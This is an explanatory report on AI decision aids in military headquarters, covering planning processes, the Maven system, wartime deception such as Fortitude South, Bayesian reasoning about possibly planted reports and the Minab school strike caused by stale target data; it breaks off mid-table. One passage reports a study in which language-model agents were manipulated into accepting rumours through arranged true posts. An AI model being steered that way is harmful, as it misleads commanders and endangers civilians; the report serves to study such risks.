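# AI aids for military commanders when information is deceptive or conflicting

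## What do AI aids do in a military headquarters, and what makes a commander's judgement reliable?

Military commanders decide with the help of a staff, the officers who gather information, work out options and write the orders. Staffs have used software in this work since the 1970s. At first it relied heavily on decision trees that experts wrote by hand, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"*. An AI aid is a newer kind of software that uses machine learning to give a commander or staff assessments, predictions or recommendations, which they may accept or reject. Officials call it an "AI decision-support system".

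Machine learning changes how such software fails. A rule-based program always gives the same output for the same input, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, so a user can trace the reason for it. A machine-learning program might compare a shape in an image with the missiles in its training data and report how closely they match. This method copes better with problems for which nobody can write rules, but it also produces errors that testers cannot anticipate. The ICRC urges particular caution with predictions and prescriptions, such as rating a vehicle 85 per cent likely to be an enemy tank and proposing long-range artillery against it. It is less wary of descriptions, such as labelling the vehicle an armoured fighting vehicle.

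### From mission to order

The US Army plans using a seven-step routine called the Military Decision Making Process. Kase, Hung and colleagues (2022), most of them at the Army Research Laboratory, describe the steps in *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning*. For example, a brigade of a few thousand soldiers might be ordered to take a bridge within 36 hours.

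The first step is receipt of the mission. The staff alert everyone concerned, work out how much time they have for planning and collect the relevant documents. A large language model, an AI system trained on text, can already help here by answering questions, summarising documents and drafting plans. It usually works with retrieval, in which software searches a database or the web and gives the model documents to base its answer on. An officer can ask which units have bridging equipment and get an answer drawn from last night's reports, if retrieval found the right ones.

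In the second step, mission analysis, the staff sort facts from assumptions and build the intelligence picture. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides the intelligence work into four stages: evaluating the battlespace, analysing it, assessing what the enemy is capable of, and predicting what the enemy will do. AI aids contribute mainly through fusion, the combining of reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate. Palantir, an American software company, sells MetaConstellation, which takes in satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' position signals and social media posts. Wood and colleagues write that its image models pick out vehicles and buildings, its language software searches text for hostile actors and their intentions, and users can set rules that trigger an alert. For the brigade, the result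 might be a map showing a tank company on the far bank. Park and colleagues stress that a plan built on a wrong prediction of the enemy is likely to fail, however well the staff do everything else.

In the third step, the staff develop courses of action, which are candidate plans for carrying out the mission. The brigade could rush the bridge, ford the river upstream and attack from behind, or land troops by helicopter. The staff discard any plan that exceeds the limits on time, space or resources.

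AI aids can draft such plans very quickly. In DASH-2, the second in a series of US Air Force experiments in 2025, human staff and AI tools planned strikes on a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the humans wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, and their faults, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, were subtle and so took more expertise to catch. According to the official account, carried by Air University, the software was about as accurate as the humans.

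The two accounts are compatible if the human plans were often faulty too, and the next experiment suggests they may have been. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, reports that people in DASH-3 took around 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable, while the best AI tools took less than a minute and 97 per cent of theirs were viable. This compares the best machines with typical humans. The simulation also could not fully include weather, which was involved in the fault in Breaking Defense's example, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The result is still impressive. It shows that AI tools can write workable plans from the inputs organisers give them, but not how well they would do with inputs from an enemy.

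The fourth step is wargaming, in which the staff play through each plan move by move, including the enemy's likely responses and the effects on civilians. Simulation software lets them play many more games. An expert told ArmyInform (2025), a Ukrainian military news agency, that AI can forecast enemy reactions and steer commanders away from high-risk plans by drawing on statistics, earlier simulations and agent-based models, in which many simulated units each follow their own rules. These forecasts deserve some suspicion, because *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) notes that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Predicting how the defenders of a bridge will behave after a missile strike is a different sort of problem from computing where the missile will land.

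Steps five and six are comparison and approval, and step seven is the written order. An AI aid can rank the plans, and a language model can draft the briefing and the order. A person used to check the picture of the situation, then the options, then the ranking. The ICRC worries that if one system does all of this in a row, the commander may face only a single yes-or-no decision at the end and approve the plan without properly checking it.

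### What is in use in late 2026

The US military has combined most of these functions in one product, Palantir's Maven Smart System. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used computer vision to sort through drone footage (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Today it merges radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into a shared map, picks the friendly unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes the line of attack and the munitions. In late 2024 the system gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which commanders could use to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

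The war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 made Maven central. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping them (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

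The language model inside Maven has since changed. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two are now in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September Maven had been off Anthropic's models for months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better and found xAI's Grok much faster. A commander cannot learn from either remark how often the new models are wrong, and what an officer had learned about the old model's mistakes may not apply to them. It is also unclear who is responsible for Maven. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization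 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office that runs it became the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the program.

Other armed forces are moving the same way, though far less about their systems is public. For Israel, *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) points to Lavender, which the magazine +972 reported on in connection with the war in Gaza. Ukraine has Delta, which gives its forces a shared picture of the battlefield, and already uses AI in its command systems. Its defence AI chief wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level from front-line unit to strategic command, according to Military Times' *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*. Russia's counterpart to Delta is Svod. C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for command and control,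 describes it as an attempt to merge drone, satellite and other intelligence and cut the delay between finding a target and firing on it. www1.ru (2025) reported that Russian forces tried Svod in combat in 2025 and planned to extend it to all their troop groupings by September 2026. The Chinese arms maker Norinco has shown a system that models the battlefield from drone data and devises strike plans, according to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025). In August 2026 China unveiled another system, which coordinates mass air strikes and helps commanders rank targets and allocate resources, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026).

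American, Russian and Chinese sources all insist that a human still decides. The general who presented the DASH-2 results said so, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds the same principle in Russian doctrine. The Chinese military's newspaper has long promised it too, though Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the promise will hold. The protection a human decision offers depends on how well the person judges when using the aid.

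### Measuring judgement

One measure of reliable judgement is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches how often the source is right. If a well-calibrated commander is "80 per cent" sure on a hundred occasions, the judgement should be right on about eighty of them. The same test applies to an AI aid and to people's trust in it. People can trust an aid too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

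Calibration alone is of little use. If three in ten incoming reports are false, an officer who marks every report "70 per cent likely true" is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the true reports from the false ones. Reliable judgement requires that ability too. Measuring it takes both the share of false reports the officer rejects and the share of true reports the officer rejects, because an officer who rejects everything catches every false report but is useless to the brigade.

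The remaining measure is whether the commander chose well given what they could have known at the time. This includes anything a phone call or a second drone flight would have revealed before the deadline, so ignorance excuses only a commander who had no time or means to check. The ICRC interprets the law of armed conflict similarly. In its reading, planners must assess information from all available sources and are unlikely to meet that duty by relying on one system's output alone.

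The result of a single battle is weak evidence of how well a commander judged, and a victory may be weak evidence of the quality of the aid that recommended the plan. Suppose one commander picks a plan with an 80 per cent chance of success and another, facing the same problem, picks a plan with a 50 per cent chance and the same expected losses. If the two outcomes are independent, both commanders get the same result half the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5), and one time in ten the commander with the worse plan wins while the other loses (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1).

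More data would not remove the uncertainty about a single event. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a coin: enough tosses will establish that heads comes up half the time, but the next toss stays as uncertain as before. They say the same applies to where an enemy will move, and quote a Russian statement that AI will end up "eliminating uncertainty" as an example of the mistake. The practical answer is to score many judgements, each worded precisely enough to score and written down with its confidence before anyone knows the result. To show the problem with vague wording, Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus' story of King Croesus, whom an oracle told that he would destroy a great empire if he went to war. He went to war and destroyed his own empire, which fit the prophecy because the oracle had not said which empire would fall.

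### Five ways for information to be bad

All of these measures depend on the information that reaches the headquarters. That information can be defective in five ways, and the brigade at the bridge could encounter all five in one night.

| Kind | What is wrong | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Something relevant is missing | No sensor covers the wood behind the far bank |
| Noisy | Readings scatter around the truth | Three drone passes in fog count four, seven and five tanks |
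| Conflicting | Sources contradict each other | A radio intercept places the tanks at the bridge; a patrol reports that they have left |
| Stale | It was once true and nobody has updated it | The map rates the bridge for tanks, but a flood weakened it last month |
| Manipulated | An opponent planted, altered or staged it | The "tanks" are inflatable decoys with a radio transmitter beside them |

Outdated information can kill even without deliberate deception, as it apparently did when a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, that American intelligence maps had not recorded as a school. Producing manipulated information no longer requires a funded deception unit. Russian sources increasingly use AI-generated or AI-altered videos to claim Ukrainian ground that Russian forces have not taken, and much of this seems to be the work of military bloggers acting on their own initiative, according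 to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026).

The kinds also overlap. The same disagreement between the intercept and the patrol could appear on the screen because the tanks moved after the first report, making it out of date, or because the enemy is faking the radio traffic.

### The question in 2022 and now

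Kase and colleagues anticipated most of this. The open problems they listed for AI in mission planning included complex decisions with several actors, "incomplete and possibly conflicting information", and units and surroundings that keep changing. They also listed the need to show a decision's consequences across many scales of distance and time, and across land, sea, air, space and cyber operations.

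Kase and colleagues explained the difficulty by comparing war with chess and Go, where AI had succeeded and both players see the whole board. In war, much of the situation is hidden, and some of what is visible is meant to mislead. Without accurate information, an AI system has difficulty estimating the risks and rewards of its own next move and of its opponent's, which it needs to plan against them. Each side is also modelling the other, including the other's model of itself. They thought people were better in such conditions, and wanted interfaces that would let software learn from soldiers' choices while giving soldiers a short list of good options with the risks attached.

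At the time this was largely a research programme. The Army's planning process included no AI guidance, and the laboratory's test systems were a small grid on which agents practised cyber deception and a terrain model that suggested routes. Four years later, one AI aid has over 100,000 American users, and language models read reports and draft plans. In at least one experiment, the best tools wrote workable plans twice as often as people did.

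Progress on distance and time has been less even. Stanley said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not good at tying in supply and procurement, which it would need to do to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. The spread of AI aids has also made deception more rewarding. Bresnick and Probasco argue that once militaries base their decisions on AI analysis of large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy in its own right.

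## Why is deception harder to handle than missing or noisy information?

Fog can make a drone miscount the tanks at a bridge, but the errors are unrelated to the commander's plans, and averaging the counts from more passes will usually bring the result closer to the truth. If the enemy has put six inflatable decoys there, the drone will count them as tanks on every pass in clear weather, and more passes will only make the staff more confident in the wrong number.

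Missing information is also easier to deal with if the staff notice the gap. They can mark the wood behind the far bank as unobserved and send a patrol. But people are often bad at noticing gaps. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, describes an experiment in which experts received a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system. One group's diagram had parts left out, and the experts overlooked omissions they should have spotted easily. An opponent can also fill a gap with false information, so that nobody sees a reason to send the patrol.

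*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) defines deception as the deliberate misrepresentation of reality to gain a competitive advantage. The deceiver tries to shape the target's beliefs in order to influence its actions and benefit from them. This intent is the main difference between deception and noise. Most random errors do little harm, but a deceiver chooses the error that will harm the victim most and can change it when the victim notices.

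In *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, Kott and Ownby (2015) call problems with an opponent "tremendously more complex" than those without one. They describe CADET, an early US Army planning aid. Officers graded its plans about as highly as those of human staffs (4.2 against 4.4 out of ten), but it did not reason explicitly about deception or concealment.

### Confusing an enemy or convincing one

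Daniel and Herbig distinguish two kinds of deception. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe. The target may delay a decision to wait for better information, or spread forces thinly to cover every possibility. Misleading deception reduces ambiguity by making one wrong answer attractive, so that the target prepares for it and neglects the other possibilities. Misleading deception can benefit the deceiver more, but it needs a target confident enough to commit everything to one possibility, and prudent commanders seldom are. When it falls short, it often leaves the target confused, which still helps the deceiver.

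The Allies used both variants to protect the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944. Their overall plan, Bodyguard, threatened invasions of Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these threats more plausible than others, but together the threats helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans that were needed more in France.

Within this plan, Fortitude South was meant to convince the Germans that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. The year before, the Allies had simulated an invasion of France but drew little response, because German intelligence thought the forces in Britain were too small for one. So in 1944, with 35 to 40 divisions available for a Channel crossing, the Allies portrayed about twice that number. They simulated troop concentrations in south-east England, spread rumours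 and planned their bombing to fit the story. Double agents working under instructions from MI5, the British security service, supported the story with reports from imaginary networks, as a UK government history blog recounts in *What's the context* (2014).

The best known of these agents was Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo. According to the BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler*, he warned the Germans of the Normandy landings in advance, but too late for them to act. The accurate warning made him more credible. In the following days he told them that Normandy was a diversion, that 75 divisions had been waiting in England, and that critical attacks would follow elsewhere. Powerful German forces stayed near Calais for six weeks after the landings to meet an invasion that the Allies never intended.

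The Germans had few ways to check the story because the British had turned Germany's whole spy network in Britain and German air reconnaissance had declined. German spymasters also earned more when their agents seemed to perform well, so they had little reason to doubt the agents' reports. The British were reading German ciphers, which let them see how the Germans were responding to the story and adjust it. When the Germans went on expecting a second invasion, the Allies extended the deception by almost two months.

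Fortitude South's success is easy to overrate. R. F. Hesketh, who helped carry it out, compared deceivers who claim too much credit to Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and thought it was raising the dust. According to The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies*, the German command never had an "undivided conviction" that the invasion would come at the Pas de Calais, and a German intelligence brief on 5 June still showed doubt. Daniel and Herbig place the deception, just before the landings, about three-quarters of the way from complete confusion to complete conviction. Its effect on the campaign is harder to measure, since nobody knows how long the Germans would have held back those forces without it.

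### Why victims are slow to correct themselves

Calais was a natural place to expect an invasion, and many Germans already expected one there. The deceivers only had to encourage that belief, which is much easier than changing someone's mind. American deception planners call this Magruder's principle, after a Confederate general. Heuer cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception worked in 91 per cent of the cases where someone tried it, and in 79 per cent of the cases it exploited what the victim already believed. The 91 per cent figure probably overstates how often deception works in general, because historians are more likely to study a famous ruse than one that nobody noticed.

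Heuer explains the pattern with experimental psychology. Analysts usually meet a problem early, when the evidence is vague, and form an impression that they don't revise enough as more evidence arrives. Because the evidence comes in pieces, no single report is enough to overturn that impression, so the analyst fits each one into it and rarely reviews them all together. An analyst who decides that a source is 80 per cent reliable tends to treat its later reports as certain. People also trust a small amount of consistent evidence more than a larger amount with some contradictions, which helps a deceiver who can keep contradictions out.

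Deception may keep influencing people even after it is exposed. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them false feedback about how well they had done. They then explained that the feedback had been fixed in advance, but the participants still believed they were good or bad at the task. Heuer infers that a double agent's reports may keep shaping an analyst's view after the analyst learns who controlled the agent. The British once tried to discredit one of their own double agents to make the others look more trustworthy, but the Germans refused to believe the man was disloyal.

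Heuer doubts that warning analysts about deception would solve this. A warning makes them more sceptical of all the evidence, so they fall back on their prior beliefs and tend to discard reports that do not fit. If the deceiver has been reinforcing those beliefs, the discarded reports are the true ones. Collecting more information is not a reliable solution either. In the experiments Heuer reviews, it generally made people more confident without making them more accurate.

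These findings are about people, and most come from laboratories. Heuer discussed them with experienced intelligence analysts, who broadly agreed that the findings matched their own work. But he admits that it is hard to show that a given bias caused a given failure.

### Three reports of an attack in the north

Even an unbiased commander or a program that calculates perfectly would have trouble with deception. Suppose an attack will come in either the north or the south, with equal probability. Each honest report is right 80 per cent of the time, and errors in honest reports are independent. Three reports arrive, and all three predict an attack in the north.

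If the attack is coming in the north, the chance that three honest reports all say so is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. If it is coming in the south, the chance that all three wrongly say north is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The probability that the attack is coming in the north is therefore 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the opponent controls every report and makes them all wrong. If the attack is coming in the north, three reports of north must be honest, and the chance of seeing them is 0.7 × 0.512 = 0.358. If it is coming in the south, either three honest reports are all wrong (0.7 × 0.008 = 0.006) or the opponent planted them (0.3), a total of 0.306. The probability of north falls to 0.358 / (0.358 + 0.306) = 54 per cent, barely better than the even odds before any reports arrived.

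If three more reports arrive and also say north, the probability falls further, to 38 per cent. Reports under the opponent's control always agree, whereas six honest reports will all be right only 26 per cent of the time. The agreement among all six therefore raises the chance that the opponent is behind them from the initial 30 per cent to 62 per cent.

In general, let *q* be the chance that an honest report is right, *d* the chance, before any reports arrive, that the opponent controls them all, and *n* the number of reports, all of which say north. Then, by Bayes' rule:

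P(north) = (1 − *d*)*q*ⁿ / [(1 − *d*)*q*ⁿ + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ + *d*]

With *q* at 80 per cent, the probability of north is:

| Reports, all saying north | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 72% | 56% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 97% | 81% | 54% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 96% | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 91% | 49% | 20% |

If deception is possible at all, the probability that the reports are true eventually falls as more of them agree. Even with a 1 per cent chance of deception, ten agreeing reports leave the commander less sure than three.

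The same effect can occur without an enemy. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how much witnesses at a police line-up prove if there is a small chance that the line-up is so biased that 90 per cent of witnesses will pick the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do. As still more witnesses agree, the probability of guilt falls back towards its starting value of 50 per cent, because a biased line-up produces the same answer whatever the truth is. In the attack example it falls towards zero, because the opponent knows the truth and reports the opposite.

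### Which assumptions matter

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the opponent controls either all the reports or none. Suppose instead that each source has an independent 30 per cent chance of being under enemy control. North is then 67 per cent likely after three reports of north, 81 per cent after six and 92 per cent after ten. More reports help again because the opponent would have had to take control of each source separately.

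So the independence of sources matters more than their number. The commander in the earlier example has three reports and a 54 per cent chance that the attack will come in the north. He then adds one drone flight that is right 80 per cent of the time and that the opponent cannot influence. If the drone finds signs of an attack in the north, the probability of north rises to 82 per cent. If it finds them in the south, the probability of north drops to 23 per cent. Either result tells the commander far more than three further reports through the suspect channels would. This fits Daniel and Herbig's history, in which British deceivers had almost complete control over what the Germans learned from England, but their deceptions were less precise and less predictable in the Mediterranean, where independent German agents kept reporting.

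Counting independent sources is harder than it looks, and having several AI systems check one another does not necessarily add any. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents read the same misleading arrangement of true posts, and their majority vote still accepted more than half of the unsupported rumours.

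The assumption that controlled reports always point the wrong way also matters. If the opponent instead picked north or south at random and made every report agree, three reports of north would leave north 77 per cent likely, and a very long run of them would bring it back to 50 per cent. An opponent who always lied would also be easy to beat, since a victim who worked this out could do the opposite of what the reports suggested. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Normandy landings and explains why lying can still work. Its model allows for players who do not reason that far, and in some cases rational players exploit them without being fooled themselves.

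Unanimity matters in the example only because the imaginary opponent never plants a dissenting report. If five reports say north and one says south, the formula therefore rules out enemy control, and north becomes 99.6 per cent likely. A cleverer opponent would plant a dissenting report. Real deceivers mix in a good deal of truth, and one expert cited by Daniel and Herbig thought a deception should be 80 to 90 per cent true. Suspicious agreement is a useful sign of deception, but its absence is only weak evidence that the reports are honest.

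The 30 per cent starting chance of deception is the hardest assumption to justify, because the reports can raise or lower a commander's suspicion but cannot establish its starting level. Two commanders can reason correctly from the same three reports, yet one who starts with a 1 per cent chance of deception will be 97 per cent sure of north, while one who starts with 30 per cent will be 54 per cent sure.

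Past data are of limited help in estimating how likely a report is to be deceptive. A staff could check how often a source has been right, but a deceiver can build a good record by telling the truth, as Garbo's early warning shows. Whaley chose his cases because they involved surprise or deception, so they do not show how often an ordinary report is part of a ruse. The starting estimate has to come partly from judgement about the opponent: what they would gain by deceiving, which channels they could reach, and whether they have used similar deceptions before.

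This choice also arises in software. A fusion program that treats all reports as honest and independent in effect sets *d* to zero, whether or not its designers meant it to. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that wrong assumptions in fusion will mislead even a superintelligent AI.

### What suspicion costs

If agreement between sources can be a sign of deception, and a source's good record can be part of the deception, a commander could find a reason to doubt any report, which may be what the deceiver wants. *Military Deception*, a Federation of American Scientists note on a US Army manual, lists delay and "operational paralysis" among the possible effects of deception that increases ambiguity.

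Suspicion can also make people reject the truth. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack had reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five fabricated plans and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as fakes. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that victims were bad at telling real plans from fake ones rather than simply too trusting, so more suspicion would not have helped. Heuer adds that deception is a tempting explanation for anything odd. It makes confused events look planned, and once an analyst believes in it, almost any evidence can be made to fit.

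In the example, suspecting deception when there is none can badly mislead the commander. Suppose the commander assumes a 30 per cent chance of deception, but nobody is interfering, and six honest reports say north. The commander will conclude that the south is the more likely target, even though six honest reports that agree would be wrong only about once in 4,000 times.

This is a serious objection to treating every report as a possible plant, but it does not justify ignoring the risk. Commanders need to know whether the suspicion is strong enough to change the decision. Say the defenders hold 90 per cent of the time if their whole force is in the right place, 10 per cent if it is in the wrong place, and 60 per cent if they split it between north and south. With three reports of an attack in the north, committing everything there is best unless the chance of enemy control is above about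 23 per cent. The commander does not have to decide whether that chance is 2 per cent or 15 per cent, because the best decision is the same.

Above that threshold, splitting the force is slightly better than committing it. At 30 per cent, splitting holds 60 per cent of the time and committing to the north holds 53 per cent. But if the sources were honest, committing would have held 89 per cent of the time, so splitting lowers the chance of holding by 29 points. The deceiver therefore gains something even when the commander recognises the danger and responds sensibly.

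Checking first can be better than either option. If the commander sends the drone that the opponent cannot influence, then commits the whole force to whichever side has become more likely, the defence holds about 74 per cent of the time, 14 percentage points more than if the force is split at once. Waiting for the drone is worthwhile if the delay would lower the chance of holding by less than that. If the attack may come before the drone returns, the commander should split the force immediately.

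## What do AI aids do when their sources disagree or are out of date?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of the adjacent Revolutionary Guards naval base, and US target data still labelled the school building as military.

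This information was out of date, and it conflicted with what at least one American analyst had noticed years earlier. Nobody has produced evidence that Iran planted or staged it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, did allege after the strike that Iran was firing missiles from schools. When the Washington Post followed up, his office only referred the paper to his remarks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprint of the Post's report.

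### How a school stayed on the target list

The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to trace the building's history. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The Post found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Albergotti (2026), citing Reuters, writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

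The target records were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database that assigns every possible target a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, was probably responsible for this entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and that its automated replacement is years late.

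In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the observation never reached commanders. A US official similarly told the Associated Press (AP) that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people developing targets did not know (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer).

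Staff reviewed the site several more times after 2019 without correcting the entry. Democratic senator Kaine complained to Hegseth that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target (Kaine, 2026). Repeated reviews can do harm if they add no new evidence, because each one makes the entry look better supported.

Old photographs are only part of the explanation. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the fence, entrances and play area were already there. Either nobody compared it with earlier pictures, or whoever did so didn't pass on the result. Albergotti's sources say reviewers who did not make that comparison would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

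The software used to develop targets alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence. Three people told CNN that officials ignored repeated alerts (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Two of them said senior commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Democratic U.S. senators (2026) pointed out in a letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

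US doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is not publicly known whether anyone ordered the vetting. The laws of war, however, require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch (2026) notes.

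These failures can also happen without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens.

### What is still disputed

The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong. Verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next door, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. The military's preliminary investigation also found the United States responsible, but President Trump told reporters in the summer that he did not think the United States was responsible.

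The causes are less certain. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Cohen's sources say the military also failed to order the in-depth intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review.

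Public knowledge of the 2019 note and the ignored alerts therefore comes mainly from anonymous officials. Several news organisations have reported parts of the same story, but their sources may all rely on the same unpublished investigation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Some details also conflict. One person told the Post that the building had been identified as a factory, while the Los Angeles Times reported that it was listed as a naval facility.

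Estimates of the death toll have changed too. Iranian officials first reported at least 175 dead. The state broadcaster later reported 155, including 120 children, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155*. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the upper limit at 168. Its count is the best available because others can check the names.

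The role of AI is the most contested point. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A former senior defence official also told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Other media reports, which O'Connor summarises, cite over-reliance on AI as a cause.

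These claims are easier to reconcile if we separate creating the error from failing to catch it. The wrong label probably predated Maven. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the larger danger is that AI amplifies existing failures, and Lawfare similarly argues that AI can turn bad data into bad strikes at unprecedented speed and scale. That is plausible for the campaign as a whole, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. It explains less about Minab, where the target was a fixed building and the planners had weeks to examine it.

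Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because software can compare satellite images or search the web far faster than analysts. It might well have identified the school if someone had set it to check. But an aid that used only the target database would have repeated the label. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies current military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

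### What an old record is worth

The simplest way to deal with stale information is to lower confidence in it as it ages. Suppose that one military site in 200 becomes civilian each year. (This figure is invented, and the real one will vary by country and type of site.) After ten years, the chance that a given site is still military is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95 per cent, so a list of 1,000 such targets would include about 49 civilian sites.

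Bayes' rule then shows how much a single contrary observation should count. Suppose an analyst who looks at a converted site notices the change 80 per cent of the time, and wrongly reports a change at one unconverted site in 50. Before the analyst reports anything, the chance that the site is civilian is 4.9 per cent. After a report that it has changed, the chance is:

(0.049 × 0.8) / (0.049 × 0.8 + 0.951 × 0.02) = 67 per cent

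A single note should be enough to change a target's assessment from routine to probable civilian site. No formula could have made that change at Minab, because the note and the target entry were in separate systems. An AI aid that has only one of two conflicting sources will report it as confidently as if there were no conflict.

Where both reports do arrive, Bayesian weighting lets the more reliable source count for more. The brigade in the earlier example has a radio intercept placing enemy tanks at a bridge and a patrol reporting that they have left. Suppose both possibilities were equally likely at first, such intercepts are right 70 per cent of the time and patrols 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. The patrol's report favours the tanks having left by 9 to 1, and the intercept favours their still being there by 7 to 3, so together the reports make it 79 per cent likely that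 the tanks have left.

If the two sources were equally reliable, they would cancel out and the answer would be 50 per cent, which is also what the staff would have believed with no reports. An aid that displays only that figure doesn't show the staff which situation they are in. If they have no reports, they need to find a source, but if two good sources conflict, they need to ask when each observation was made and whether the enemy is faking the radio traffic.

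### Grading the source and the report

Bayesian weighting requires an estimate of how reliable each source is. Intelligence staffs usually express this with the Admiralty code, which grades the source with a letter and the information with a number. The code dates back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War, and NATO still uses it.

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
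| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
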